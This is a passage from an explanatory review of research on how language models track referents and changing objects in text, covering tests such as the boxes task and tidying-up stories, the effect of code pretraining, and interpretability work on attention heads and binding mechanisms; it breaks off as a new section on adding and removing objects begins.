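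This problem is smaller in their sentences with "or". "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" is acceptable, while "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden by the librarian" is not. The models almost always preferred the acceptable one. Removing "either" doesn't change the meaning, but without it the models were close to chance. People still showed the expected preference more strongly than any model.

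### Would more data fix it?

Schuster and Linzen doubted that training on even more data would make models handle referents as humans do. GPT-3 was still inconsistent after training on about 500 billion tokens, far more language than any person encounters. They suggested giving models an explicit memory for referents, training them on texts annotated with meanings, or connecting their language to the real world.

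Their own results only partly support this. GPT-3 did best throughout, and the share of sets in which the model ignored the context fell from 52.3 to 7 percent between the smallest model and the largest. That decline looks as if it had not yet leveled off. But the free continuations showed almost no improvement in references to things that didn't exist. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training data from that of model size, because GPT-3 had about 60 times as much training text as GPT-2 and over 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 model.

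In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026), Vázquez Martínez and Yang studied this question by looking at the choice between "the" and "a". They used recordings of 12 children aged two to three talking with their mothers. When a mother says "I'll make you a gate", the child may answer with "a gate" or "the gate", depending on which gate the child means. The researchers measured how often speakers switch between the two words when they repeat each other's nouns, then calculated how often 45 models would switch at the same points in the children's speech.

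| Speaker or model | Training text | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Adults talking to adults | | 21.5% |
| Children | 10–20 million words heard | 22.6% |
| ltgbert-10m-2024 | 10 million words | 43.3% |
| ltg-bert-bnc | 100 million words | 22.5% |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion tokens | 25.2% |
| roberta-base | 30 billion words | 23.9% |

Only ltg-bert-bnc and roberta-base matched people on both the switching rate and a second measure, which checks whether a speaker combines "the" and "a" freely with different nouns. Training on more text than a child hears seems to have helped, since no model trained on a child-sized amount did both. But GPT-2 narrowly failed despite training on far more text than ltg-bert-bnc, so the amount was not decisive. The switching rate is also a coarse measure, because a model could switch as often as people do but in the wrong places. All 45 models had fewer than a billion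 parameters.

The Llama results are just as mixed. In one of Zhu and Frank's comparisons involving two dogs, accuracy fell as Llama 2 models got larger. Only the largest Llama 3 model beat chance on the hardest comparison. Meta had trained both Llama 3 models on much more text than Llama 2, but the smaller one stayed at chance.

Some evidence suggests that extra training on meaning helps. Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster (2026), in *There is No Spoon*, tested whether models recognise that "Neo bends the spoon" takes the existence of a spoon for granted. Models trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave the most coherent results. Instruction-trained models tended to rely on surface cues and were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The models in the study included an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the results don't show that a much larger model would need the same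 extra training.

The 2022 prediction therefore remains open. The later studies show that training on more text does not guarantee success, but none of them repeats the two-noun test on models that differ only in the amount of training text.

### What is known about current models

The closest evidence on recent commercial models concerns negation in general. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" to questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

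A model that ignores "not" in a question might also ignore it in "John doesn't own a dog", but the tasks are quite different. Few people ask for something that is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. In a story, negation is common, and the model only has to take it into account in the next sentence.

A model may also register negation and still answer questions about it wrongly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found components in open models that handled negation correctly, while attention in the late layers promoted simple shortcuts. Switching off those late attention components greatly improved accuracy.

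Newer results are lacking partly because the tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences. Zhu and Frank could not get these for OpenAI's more recent models, since the company's interface doesn't provide probabilities for text that the user supplies. The free-continuation test doesn't require probabilities, so anyone could repeat it by having a current chatbot and people continue the same texts, then counting how often each refers to something that the context mentions but doesn't establish as existing. The contexts would have to be new, because Schuster and Linzen put their 256 online in 2022 and warn that training on similar examples would probably raise a model's score.

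## Can models follow things that move or change during a text?

Large language models can follow an object through several moves in a short text. When Drożdż and Heilbron gave two models with about 70 billion parameters short stories about people tidying their rooms, both models almost always gave the right place for each object. Researchers disagree about how small a model can be and still do this, and about whether it needs training on computer code. Part of the disagreement is about testing, because on some tests a model can get many answers right by repeating what the text said at the start.

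### Beakers that mostly stay the same

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked inside BART and T5, two language models with fewer than 250 million parameters, for a record of things that change during a text. They mainly used Alchemy, a set of texts about seven beakers. Each text lists the amount of coloured liquid in each beaker, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix. For example, if beaker 1 holds one unit of green and beaker 3 holds three units of red, pouring beaker 3 into beaker 1 and mixing leaves beaker 1 with four units of brown and beaker 3 empty.

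Li and colleagues trained BART and T5 to predict the next instruction. They then trained a probe to identify each beaker's final contents from the models' activity at the words that first described that beaker. Both models process a whole text before they write anything, so their activity at the early words can reflect what happens later. The probe was correct for 75.5 percent of the beakers with T5 and 75.0 percent with BART.

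This looks like good tracking, but most of the beakers were easy. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, pointed out that each instruction changes at most two beakers, so 62.7 percent of the beakers had the same contents as at the start. Another 24.9 percent had started with liquid and ended up empty. An instruction to drain the fourth beaker is enough to predict that result, whatever the beaker held before. The probe did very differently on the rest:

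| Final state of the beaker | Share of all beakers | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or empty | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| New contents | 12.4% | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues' own analysis of the probe's errors on BART supports the same conclusion. Whenever the probe was wrong about a beaker, it had predicted either the original contents or an empty beaker. It was almost never right about new contents, so it must have given one of those two answers nearly every time.

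But the probe may have missed some of the information in BART's activity. Li and colleagues also trained a decoder, the part of BART that writes text, to produce the final contents from the same activity. The decoder got all seven beakers right in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.6 percent for the probe. Beakers whose contents stay the same can't explain this result, because a program that predicts no change never gets all seven right. The decoder may have computed part of the answer itself, but it scored 0 percent when the researchers started from a random network, so BART's earlier training must have contributed to the score.

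Li and colleagues also intervened on the models' activity. They took two texts in which the beakers started with the same contents. The first text ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and the second with an instruction to drain the second. They then replaced the first text's activity for the second beaker with activity from the second text. If this activity records what a beaker holds, the model should continue as though both beakers were empty and not tell anyone to pour from either. About 75 percent of T5's continuations fitted that situation, compared with 38 and 29 percent for the two unaltered texts. Kim and Schuster object that every text in this experiment drained a beaker completely. The result shows that the word "drain" affects the activity for a beaker, but not that the activity could represent contents such as four units of brown.

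A second set of texts, transcripts of a text adventure game, had a similar weakness. The probe labelled 96.9 percent of objects and pairs of objects correctly for T5, but some facts, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom, never changed from game to game. Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer from the training data would score 88.5 percent.

### Seven boxes

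Kim and Schuster then designed their own test, the boxes task, which looks only at what a model writes. Each item lists the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence that says what one of the boxes contains. One of their items changes the boxes like this:

| Text | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 6 |
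|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting contents* | guitar | chemical | glass, knife |
| Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4. | guitar | chemical, glass | knife |
| Put the gift into Box 5. | guitar | chemical, glass | knife |
| Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. | empty | chemical, glass | knife, guitar |
| Put the milk into Box 4. | empty | chemical, glass, milk | knife, guitar |
| Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3. | empty | chemical, glass, milk | knife, guitar |

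The question is about Box 6, so the right answer is the guitar and the knife, in either order. A model that repeats the starting contents will answer "the glass and the knife". An answer is correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else.

Kim and Schuster set four rules to block shortcuts. First, a model shouldn't be able to guess the answer from its training data, as it could if the task put eggs in a bowl. A program therefore filled the boxes at random from a list of 100 everyday nouns such as "book" and "brain". Second, no single word should give the answer away, so the basic task has no instruction that just empties a box. The other two rules apply when a model is given solved examples first. The examples should share few words with the test item, and a model shouldn't be able to answer by copying an example and swapping in new object names.

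Three harder versions test these rules further. In one, the solved examples describe a furby in Container A, while the test items use boxes and different objects, so they share only the words "the" and "into". In another, an operation moves "the contents of Box 2" without naming them, so the model has to infer what was there. The third has objects of the same type in different colours, such as a red guitar and a blue one. The blue guitar may then be called only "the guitar" when it moves from Box 2 to Box 6, and the model has to use the earlier description to answer that Box 6 now contains the blue guitar.

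Kim and Schuster reported results by the number of operations that had affected the box, to separate easy cases from hard ones. They also compared the models with a program that guesses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. This is a stronger baseline than guessing from the whole text.

Only GPT-3.5 clearly beat this program in their main comparison. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the starting contents. Even after seven operations on a box, GPT-3.5 named its exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Changing the wording of the solved examples lowered its accuracy only slightly. It had more trouble when the text left the contents unnamed or made it unclear which guitar was meant, and its accuracy then fell quickly towards the guessing program's as the number of operations grew. GPT-4, which came out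 soon afterwards, did considerably better on all three datasets Kim and Schuster gave it, though it too made more errors after more operations.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models gather the relevant facts only when they are asked about a particular box. A model can therefore answer correctly without having updated the boxes one operation at a time.

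### Does training on code help?

To find out why GPT-3.5 succeeded and GPT-3 failed, Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models. The three trained on large amounts of code all did better than the three trained mainly on ordinary text. Training on human feedback didn't explain the difference, because one of the successful models had none. Kim and Schuster suggested that programs may give a model practice in tracking. If a program sets x to 3 and later adds 1 to it, a model can predict the rest of the program better by following the value of x. But OpenAI had disclosed little about these models, so they may have differed in other ways too.

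Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with open models. The second model in each pair is the first one with further training on code. Combining their results for all boxes affected by at least one operation gives these figures:

| Models | Parameters | Before code training | After code training |
|---|---|---|---|
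| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 7 billion | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 13 billion | 17.9% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 70 billion | 49.2% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Gemma and CodeGemma | 8 billion | 24.0% | 30.2% |

The guessing program gets 14.1 percent of these boxes right. The smallest Llama 2 and DeepSeek models do worse without code training, probably because they often repeat a box's starting contents, which an operation has usually changed.

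Training on additional code raised accuracy in every pair. DeepSeek had the biggest gain and also the most additional code, 2 trillion tokens compared with 500 billion for Code Llama. Size helped too, as the largest Llama 2 did better without the additional code than the 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama. For the smallest Llama 2, training for chat raised accuracy from 5.8 to 24.9 percent, a much bigger gain than from code.

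Some of the gain from training on code may have little to do with tracking. Smaller models often broke the required format or left out boxes, so Kim and colleagues restricted every model's output to the right pattern. This alone raised the largest Llama 2's score on all boxes from 55 to 62 percent. Even then, the smallest Llama 2 gave the correct contents for only 66 percent of the boxes that no operation had touched, where it just had to repeat the text. Code Llama of the same size did so for 91 percent. Code training had apparently made that model better at copying from a list, which helps with this task whether or not anything moves.

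The models trained on code had also had more training overall, so any improvement might come from the additional data rather than the code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) criticize comparisons of Llama 2 with Code Llama for this reason in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*

In Kim and colleagues' tests, further training on mathematics brought only small and inconsistent gains, which suggests that extra training data of just any kind isn't enough. But one of the mathematical datasets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's additional data, and the models trained on more mathematics had already been trained on the code. The tests therefore can't rule out an effect of the amount of data.

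### Stories about tidying up

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes task was closer to running a program than to reading, and that people would struggle with it without time and a pen. They instead wrote templates for short stories, and a program filled in the names, objects and places. In one story, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out the window. The reader has to say where the key is.

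The stories have five levels of complexity. At level 1, someone puts one object in one place, and at level 2 that object moves to a second place. Level 3 has two objects and three places, level 4 has three of each, and level 5 has four of each. In the stories with several objects, the researchers varied which object they asked about, giving 11 kinds of item across the five levels.

The researchers tested each kind in two ways. In free recall, the reader completed a sentence such as "The key is in the ...". In the forced choice, people picked the more sensible of two continuations, one of which had the character later take the object from the wrong place. For models, the researchers checked which continuation had the higher probability.

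The 48 human participants, all native English speakers, had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They saw only levels 1 to 4, because level 4 was already demanding. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded people who scored below 50 percent on a task, which left 41 participants for free recall and 43 for the forced choice. Average accuracy was 75.3 percent in free recall and 79.3 percent in the forced choice. From level 1 to level 4, it fell from 87.2 to 65.0 percent in free recall and from 89.0 to 76.0 percent in the forced choice. The position of the object in the story made no clear difference, so people seem to have struggled with the number of things to follow rather than with remembering the earlier sentences.

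The models were eight sizes of Pythia, four sizes of OLMo 2, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. These are some of the results:

| Reader | Free recall | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Pythia, 70 million | | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2 with instruction training, 1 billion | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2 with instruction training, 13 billion | 65.6% | |
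| OLMo 2 with instruction training, 32 billion | 93.5% | |
| Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 | near 100% | near 100% |

Pythia's accuracy in the forced choice rose with every increase in size, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that it reached the human level at 410 million parameters. More complex stories were harder for people and the smaller models, but not for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The base version of the largest OLMo 2 was an exception to the trend, doing worse in the forced choice than the version with 13 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that changes to its training caused this.

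The claim about 410 million parameters applies only to the forced choice. In free recall, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters still scored about ten points below people, although some of that gap may come from weak question answering.

The models and the people were also not tested under quite the same conditions. The participants seem to have answered from memory, whereas a model can use the whole story while it computes its answer. Kim and Schuster had argued that a proper comparison would let people reread the text, and they had no trouble with the box task themselves when they could reread it. However, the models' averages cover harder stories, since levels 1 and 2 made up 8 of each person's 18 items per task but only 2 of the 11 kinds given to the models. A score above 79.3 percent therefore means that a model did better than people who read once under time pressure, not that it did better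 than people could if they read carefully.

Drożdż and Heilbron also checked whether the models relied on familiar combinations, such as keys in drawers. They replaced the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard", or with improbable things such as a squid, a volcano or justice. The models gave the stories with made-up words probabilities at least $10^{17}$ times lower, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of that on the ordinary stories. This is good evidence that the models used the story rather than general knowledge about where people keep their keys.

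### Can a model pass without following the moves?

The made-up words replaced only the objects. The places were still bags, boxes, baskets and drawers, so this control can't detect shortcuts that depend on the places. Drożdż and Heilbron print one forced-choice item of each kind, and these items have two such shortcuts.

A model that gives higher probabilities to words already in the text would tend to get both the level 1 and level 2 items right. In the level 1 item, Dora puts a photo into a bag, the only place the story has mentioned. In the right continuation, she later takes it from the bag and puts it into the drawer, which adds one new place. In the wrong one, she takes it from the drawer and puts it into the box, which adds two. At level 2, the wrong continuation names one new place and the right one names none.

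This can't explain much of the models' success. In the other nine printed items, the two continuations name equally many new places. If a model got levels 1 and 2 entirely right by repeating words and guessed everywhere else, it would score

$$\frac{2 + 9 \times 0.5}{11} \approx 59\%$$

The best Pythia model scored 89.6 percent. The smallest, which one might expect to rely most on such a simple habit, scored only 53.5 percent. With 550 items, that is hardly distinguishable from chance.

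The more serious shortcut concerns where the wrong continuation says the object was:

| In the wrong continuation, the character takes the object from | Kinds of item |
|---|---|
| a place that the story never mentions | 3 (one each at levels 1, 3 and 4) |
| a place where the story has put only other objects | 6 (two at level 4, four at level 5) |
| the place where the object used to be | 2 (one each at levels 2 and 3) |

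Only the last two kinds require a model to distinguish an object's present place from its former one. Suppose a model links each object to every place where it has been but has no information about the order. It can reject the wrong continuation in nine of the 11 kinds, and if it guesses on the other two, it will score

$$\frac{9 + 2 \times 0.5}{11} \approx 91\%$$

That is slightly more than the largest Pythia scored and well above the human average. If the printed items are typical, the 410-million-parameter model's human-level accuracy is good evidence that a small model binds objects to places, but weak evidence that it updates the place when an object moves. Accuracy on the level 3 items that use the object's former place would be more informative, because every place in those items appears in the story. Drożdż and Heilbron have published their code, so anyone could calculate it.

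Free recall is a better test of updating, because the former place is always available as a wrong answer. It still allows a shortcut, though a weaker one. In the printed items, always naming the last place mentioned gives the right answer for six of the 11 kinds, or 55 percent. OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters scored 55.3 percent, so it may have been doing no more than this. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 93.5 percent, far more than this strategy could achieve. That result and the near-perfect recall of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 are the strongest evidence in the study that models follow the moves.

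The form of the answers can also distort multiple-choice scores. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained models scored about 42 percent on a tracking task for small models, far above chance, because the scoring favoured answers of certain lengths and with certain common words. Accuracy was lowest on items with no operations and highest on those with five, the reverse of what real tracking would produce. Drożdż and Heilbron's continuations are nearly equal in length and their smallest model was close to chance, so they probably avoided this problem. Testing an untrained Pythia would be an easy way to check.

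### Why the boxes and the stories give different answers

On boxes whose contents an operation had affected, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did worse than random guessing. On the stories, a model with less than a tenth as many parameters matched people. These results are compatible, because the tasks differ in several ways:

| | Boxes | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is in this box? | Where is this object? |
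| Number of places | 7 | up to 4 |
| Number of events | up to 12 | up to 4 |
| Answer | an exact list of objects | one of two continuations, or one word |
| Score from guessing | about 14% on affected boxes | 50% in the forced choice |

A model can locate one object from that object's last move alone, but to list what is in a box, it has to find every object that was put there and exclude any that have since been taken out. A single mistake also makes the whole list wrong, whereas a model can choose correctly between two continuations with only a slight preference for the right one.

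Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that earlier estimates of how large a model must be reflect the demands of the boxes task rather than of tracking itself. The differences in the table make this plausible, but the two studies have no models in common, so they can't show which difference matters. It would help to run the same models on both tasks, and to swap the questions by asking which box the guitar is in and what the drawer in a story contains.

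Neither study isolates the effect of code. Kim and colleagues' models were trained on more data as well as more code. Drożdż and Heilbron's small models succeeded without specialized code training, but the researchers acknowledge that both Pythia and OLMo 2 had some code in their training data. The success of a 410-million-parameter Pythia on the stories therefore shows that a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of tokens of additional code, but a model trained on no code might still do worse.

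T5 offers some evidence about models trained on hardly any code, because its training text came from web pages that had been filtered to remove most of it. When Kim and Schuster trained T5 directly on the boxes task, it became nearly perfect at the basic version. An identical network without the earlier training on text did far worse, mostly answering that the box was empty. Training on ordinary text had evidently prepared T5 to learn the task.

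However, T5 learned a fairly narrow skill. After training on examples with at most two operations, it was right more than 45 percent of the time on longer sequences. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the training examples were worded differently from the test. When the test had both longer sequences and different wording, T5 did no better than the guessing program.

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and code. Petty and colleagues did this for other tasks, using models with 374 million parameters. In one series, they replaced part of the text with code and kept the total at 132 billion tokens. In another, they added code to the full text and trained comparison models on the same total amount of text alone. More code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks with formally structured answers, but it could harm performance on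 tasks that depend on grammar or world knowledge.

The boxes task, with its fixed lists, resembles the tasks that improved, while the stories are closer to ordinary language. Training on code might therefore help with the boxes but not the stories. Models like Petty and colleagues' would be large enough to test this, since they are about the size of the Pythia model that matched people on the stories.

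## How does a model find the right referent internally?

To complete the sentence "Box 1 contains the ...", a language model searches the earlier text for the words about Box 1 and copies the object it finds there. Researchers have traced this search in several open models by altering the models' internal activity and seeing how the answers change. They can now explain in fairly good detail how models link objects to places in short texts where nothing moves. When objects move, models seem to combine the facts about a box only when they have to say what is in it. The way models handle removed objects also causes mistakes that earlier tests had not revealed.

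### Attention heads and the vector at each word

All the models discussed here are transformers, which compute a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in a text. The vector at "she" starts out representing little more than the word itself. It then passes through a series of layers, 32 in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, and each layer adds information to it, such as that "she" refers to Maria. The final vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

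Attention heads, which are components of each layer, carry information from one token's vector to another's. Each head gives every token a query, which works like a search term, and a key, which works like an index entry. For the token at position $j$, the head compares the query $q_j$ with the key $k_i$ at every position up to $j$ and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le j}\exp(q_j \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

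Here $d$ is the length of the query. The head also takes a third vector, the value $v_i$, from each position. It computes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at $j$. If nearly all the weight falls on "apple", the head in effect copies information about the apple. Information can only move forward through the text, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector at "tea" can take in information about Tim, but not vice versa.

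### Copying what came next

The best-known heads that copy from earlier text are induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how each works with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text has mentioned Jeremy Clarkson once and has now reached "Jeremy" again. The earlier head adds to each token's vector a record of the token just before it, so the vector at "Clarkson" records that "Jeremy" came before. The induction head matches the new "Jeremy" to that record and makes "Clarkson" more probable as the next word.

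The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the name doesn't need to have appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues suspect that similar heads also match words that are similar but not identical, and that such heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text. In small models, switching off induction heads greatly reduced this ability. In large models, the evidence that they account for most of it is mainly correlational.

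Over 80 percent of LAMBADA's answers appear earlier in the passage, but strict induction needs more than that. The word just before the gap must also have appeared earlier, with the answer right after it. Applying the rule to three of the passages gives quite different results:

| Missing word | Word before the gap | Effect of strict copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel | said | raises "Gabriel", "Heather" and "Flannery", who have all followed "said" |
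| camera | the | raises "shutter", from "click the shutter" |
| coffee | of | cannot supply "coffee", which the passage never mentions |

In the "Gabriel" passage, induction narrows the choice to three names, but some other mechanism is needed to identify whose turn it is to speak, a cue that Chu and colleagues' 2017 reader also used. Induction is also good at completing a name that has already appeared, so programs that score only the last token of "Flannery" mostly test copying.

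Models also tend to repeat words already in the text, even without a matching word. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed that putting the word "Asia" in front of "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" a more likely answer. Even a random word such as "Promotion" can become 10 to 100 times more probable, though it usually remains unlikely. The effect shrank drastically when the researchers switched off between 3 and 10 percent of the model's attention heads. On LAMBADA, this tendency should favour names in the passage over other names without helping to choose among them. Running LAMBADA with these heads and the induction heads switched off would show how many right answers depend on copying.

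Some heads copy a word's meaning instead of its tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and pass on the whole word. Switching these off in Llama 2 made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at exact copying. With the ordinary induction heads switched off instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. On LAMBADA, a paraphrase would often count as wrong.

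### Labels that link a person to a place

A model needs more than copying to answer a question about one of several similar referents. Given that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to link Bob to Thailand before it can output "Bangkok" as the city where he lives. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with labels. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" carry one label, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another. The model then retrieves the country with Bob's label.

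The labels are themselves vectors, which the model appears to simply add to its representation of the word:

$$\text{activity at "Thailand"} \approx f(\text{Thailand}) + b(\text{second pair})$$

This makes a precise prediction. If a researcher subtracts the second pair's label from "Thailand", adds the first pair's, and makes the opposite change to "France", the model should say that Alice lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over many texts, then made such swaps in a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. This is how often it still gave the answers that the original text supports:

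| Change | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change the countries by random vectors of the same size | 98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the right answers because Alice and France match again. The random changes show that the swaps didn't work merely by disrupting the model. The researchers also altered the information about each word's position, so that the two names in effect changed places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was matching labels rather than picking the nearest country.

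The labels play much the same role as the numbers on Heim's file cards. They are fairly general. Labels taken from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on texts about three people and their countries, compared with 88 percent for labels from the people-and-countries texts themselves and 33 percent for guessing. But labels from short biographies gave only 47 percent, and in one question-answering task the model used a different method. These texts are also very simple, with two or three people and one fact about each.

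### Tracing an apple in Box 1

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how information passes between attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Each of their texts lists the contents of seven boxes, which never change, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them. A shortened example is "The apple is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 2. Box 1 contains the". They found four groups of heads that pass the information along.

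| Where | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| the first "1" | gather information about the clause "The apple is in Box 1" |
| the "1" in the last sentence | look back to the first "1" and copy which position in the list it belongs to |
| the final "the" | copy that position from the "1" in the last sentence |
| the final "the", in later layers | use the position to find "apple", then copy the word |

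Until the last step, the heads pass on a position in the list rather than the object's name. The evidence comes from texts with different boxes and objects. In one text, the document, the pot and the cross are in Boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about Box X. The researchers inserted activity from another text, where the question was about the third of three boxes, which held a computer. The model then tended to answer "cross", the third object in its own text. If the heads had passed on the object's name, it would have answered "computer".

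The circuit consists of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. When the other heads' outputs were replaced by their averages, the model still got 66 percent of the items right, the same as with all its heads. Random sets of 72 heads got almost none right. Two versions of the model trained further on arithmetic scored 82 percent. Their circuits were larger but worked the same way, and most of the gain came from better fetching. When Prakash and colleagues transferred the output of the fetching heads from these versions to the original model, its accuracy rose to their level.

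Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, later found the same pattern in larger models and more complicated texts. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second, then copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the vector at "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of the same labels reach the last token, and a head there uses them to find the matching labels at "coffee". The researchers call this a lookback. An induction head matches a repeated word, whereas a lookback matches a label that the model has stored in two places.

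Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters carries a label for the answer, such as "the first drink", for many layers before it retrieves the word itself. An experiment showed this by replacing the model's activity at the last token with activity from another story, where the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned. With activity from layers 34 to 52, the model changed its answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in its own story. With activity from after layer 56, it answered "tea".

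When the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback brings information about Carla into the answer about what Bob believes. This partly meets Karttunen's requirement that the machine keep different people's worlds separate. But the stories have only two characters, and the researchers analysed only stories about which the models had answered correctly.

### Three routes to the same answer

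Position in the list works well with two or three items but becomes unreliable with more. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 and found that models combine it with two other methods. To separate the three, they used pairs of texts like these:

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
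| Other | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied activity at the last token from the other text into the original. The model's new answer reveals what that activity contained:

- If it held the position "second", the model answers "jam".
- If it held the name in the question, "Ann", the model answers "ale".
- If it held a pointer to the answer itself, the model answers "pie".

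To answer "Who loves tea?", the model uses a pointer that leads back to "Tim". It can't search for a name with "tea" stored next to it, because the vector at "Tim" comes before "tea" and so can't record what Tim loves. The researchers checked that this was a pointer by looking at cases where the answer in the other text was a word missing from the original, such as "cod". The model did not answer "cod". It would have done so if the activity had held the word itself.

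Near the start and end of a list of 20, the models relied almost entirely on position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring places in the list. A fuzzy sense of position thus narrows the search, and the name or the pointer settles it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues express this as a score for the item at place $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{name}}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{point}}[i = i_R]$$

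The first term is a bell curve centred on the position $i_P$, and it is widest when that position is in the middle of the list. The brackets equal 1 for the item that the name or pointer picks out and 0 for all others. The weights for the name and the pointer also depend on where those items are in the list. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predicted probabilities scored 0.95 against those of a small Gemma model. A formula using exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

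Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this mixture. The finding makes the "first drink" account incomplete rather than wrong, because the earlier experiments used short lists, where position is most reliable.

### Finding two referents for "them"

A plural pronoun needs more than one referent. Dang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and the same sentence with an object, "her bike", in place of the sister. "Them" is a natural next word in the first sentence but not in the second. The researchers wrote 300 sentences of each kind and kept those of the first kind for which the model predicted "them". They then replaced the activity of one head at a time with its activity from the matching sentence of the second kind and measured how much less probable "them" became.

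In Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, they identified three kinds of head:

| Heads | Layer | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation | 13 | from "her" to "Mary", and from "he" to "John" |
| Plurality formation | mainly 17 | from the last word to all of "Mary and her sister", but only to "Mary and her" when "bike" follows |
| Pronoun selection | 23 | from the last word to "Mary" and "sister" before "them", but to "Mary" before "her" |

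The more the selection heads attended to the sister relative to Mary, the more probable "them" was (a correlation of almost 0.8). The word joining the two people also affected the pronoun. In a statistical model of the results, "them" was about 33 percentage points more probable than a singular pronoun after "Mary and David" and about 34 points less probable after "Mary with David". Consistent with this, the plurality formation head gave almost no attention to the second person after "with". Dang and colleagues found similar heads in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT-2.

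This is good evidence that these heads affect the choice of "them", but weaker evidence that they form a new referent for the pair. Replacing activity from the "sister" sentence with activity from the "bike" sentence also gives the later layers the information that the second thing is a bike, so a head that only detected whether the second noun was a person could produce the same drop in "them". The researchers acknowledge that the circuit may not be specific to coreference. They tested only "them" after a phrase that names both members of the pair, so the results may not extend to "both", or to "they" when the text introduces two people in separate sentences.

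### Putting things in and taking them out

Tang and colleagues used a version of the boxes task to examine what happens inside a model when the contents of boxes change. Their main model was CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, but they also studied Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and a small Gemma model. A text might start with the peach in Box 1, add a watch to that box, and then move the apple there from Box 0. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", so the next word should be "peach", "watch" or "apple".

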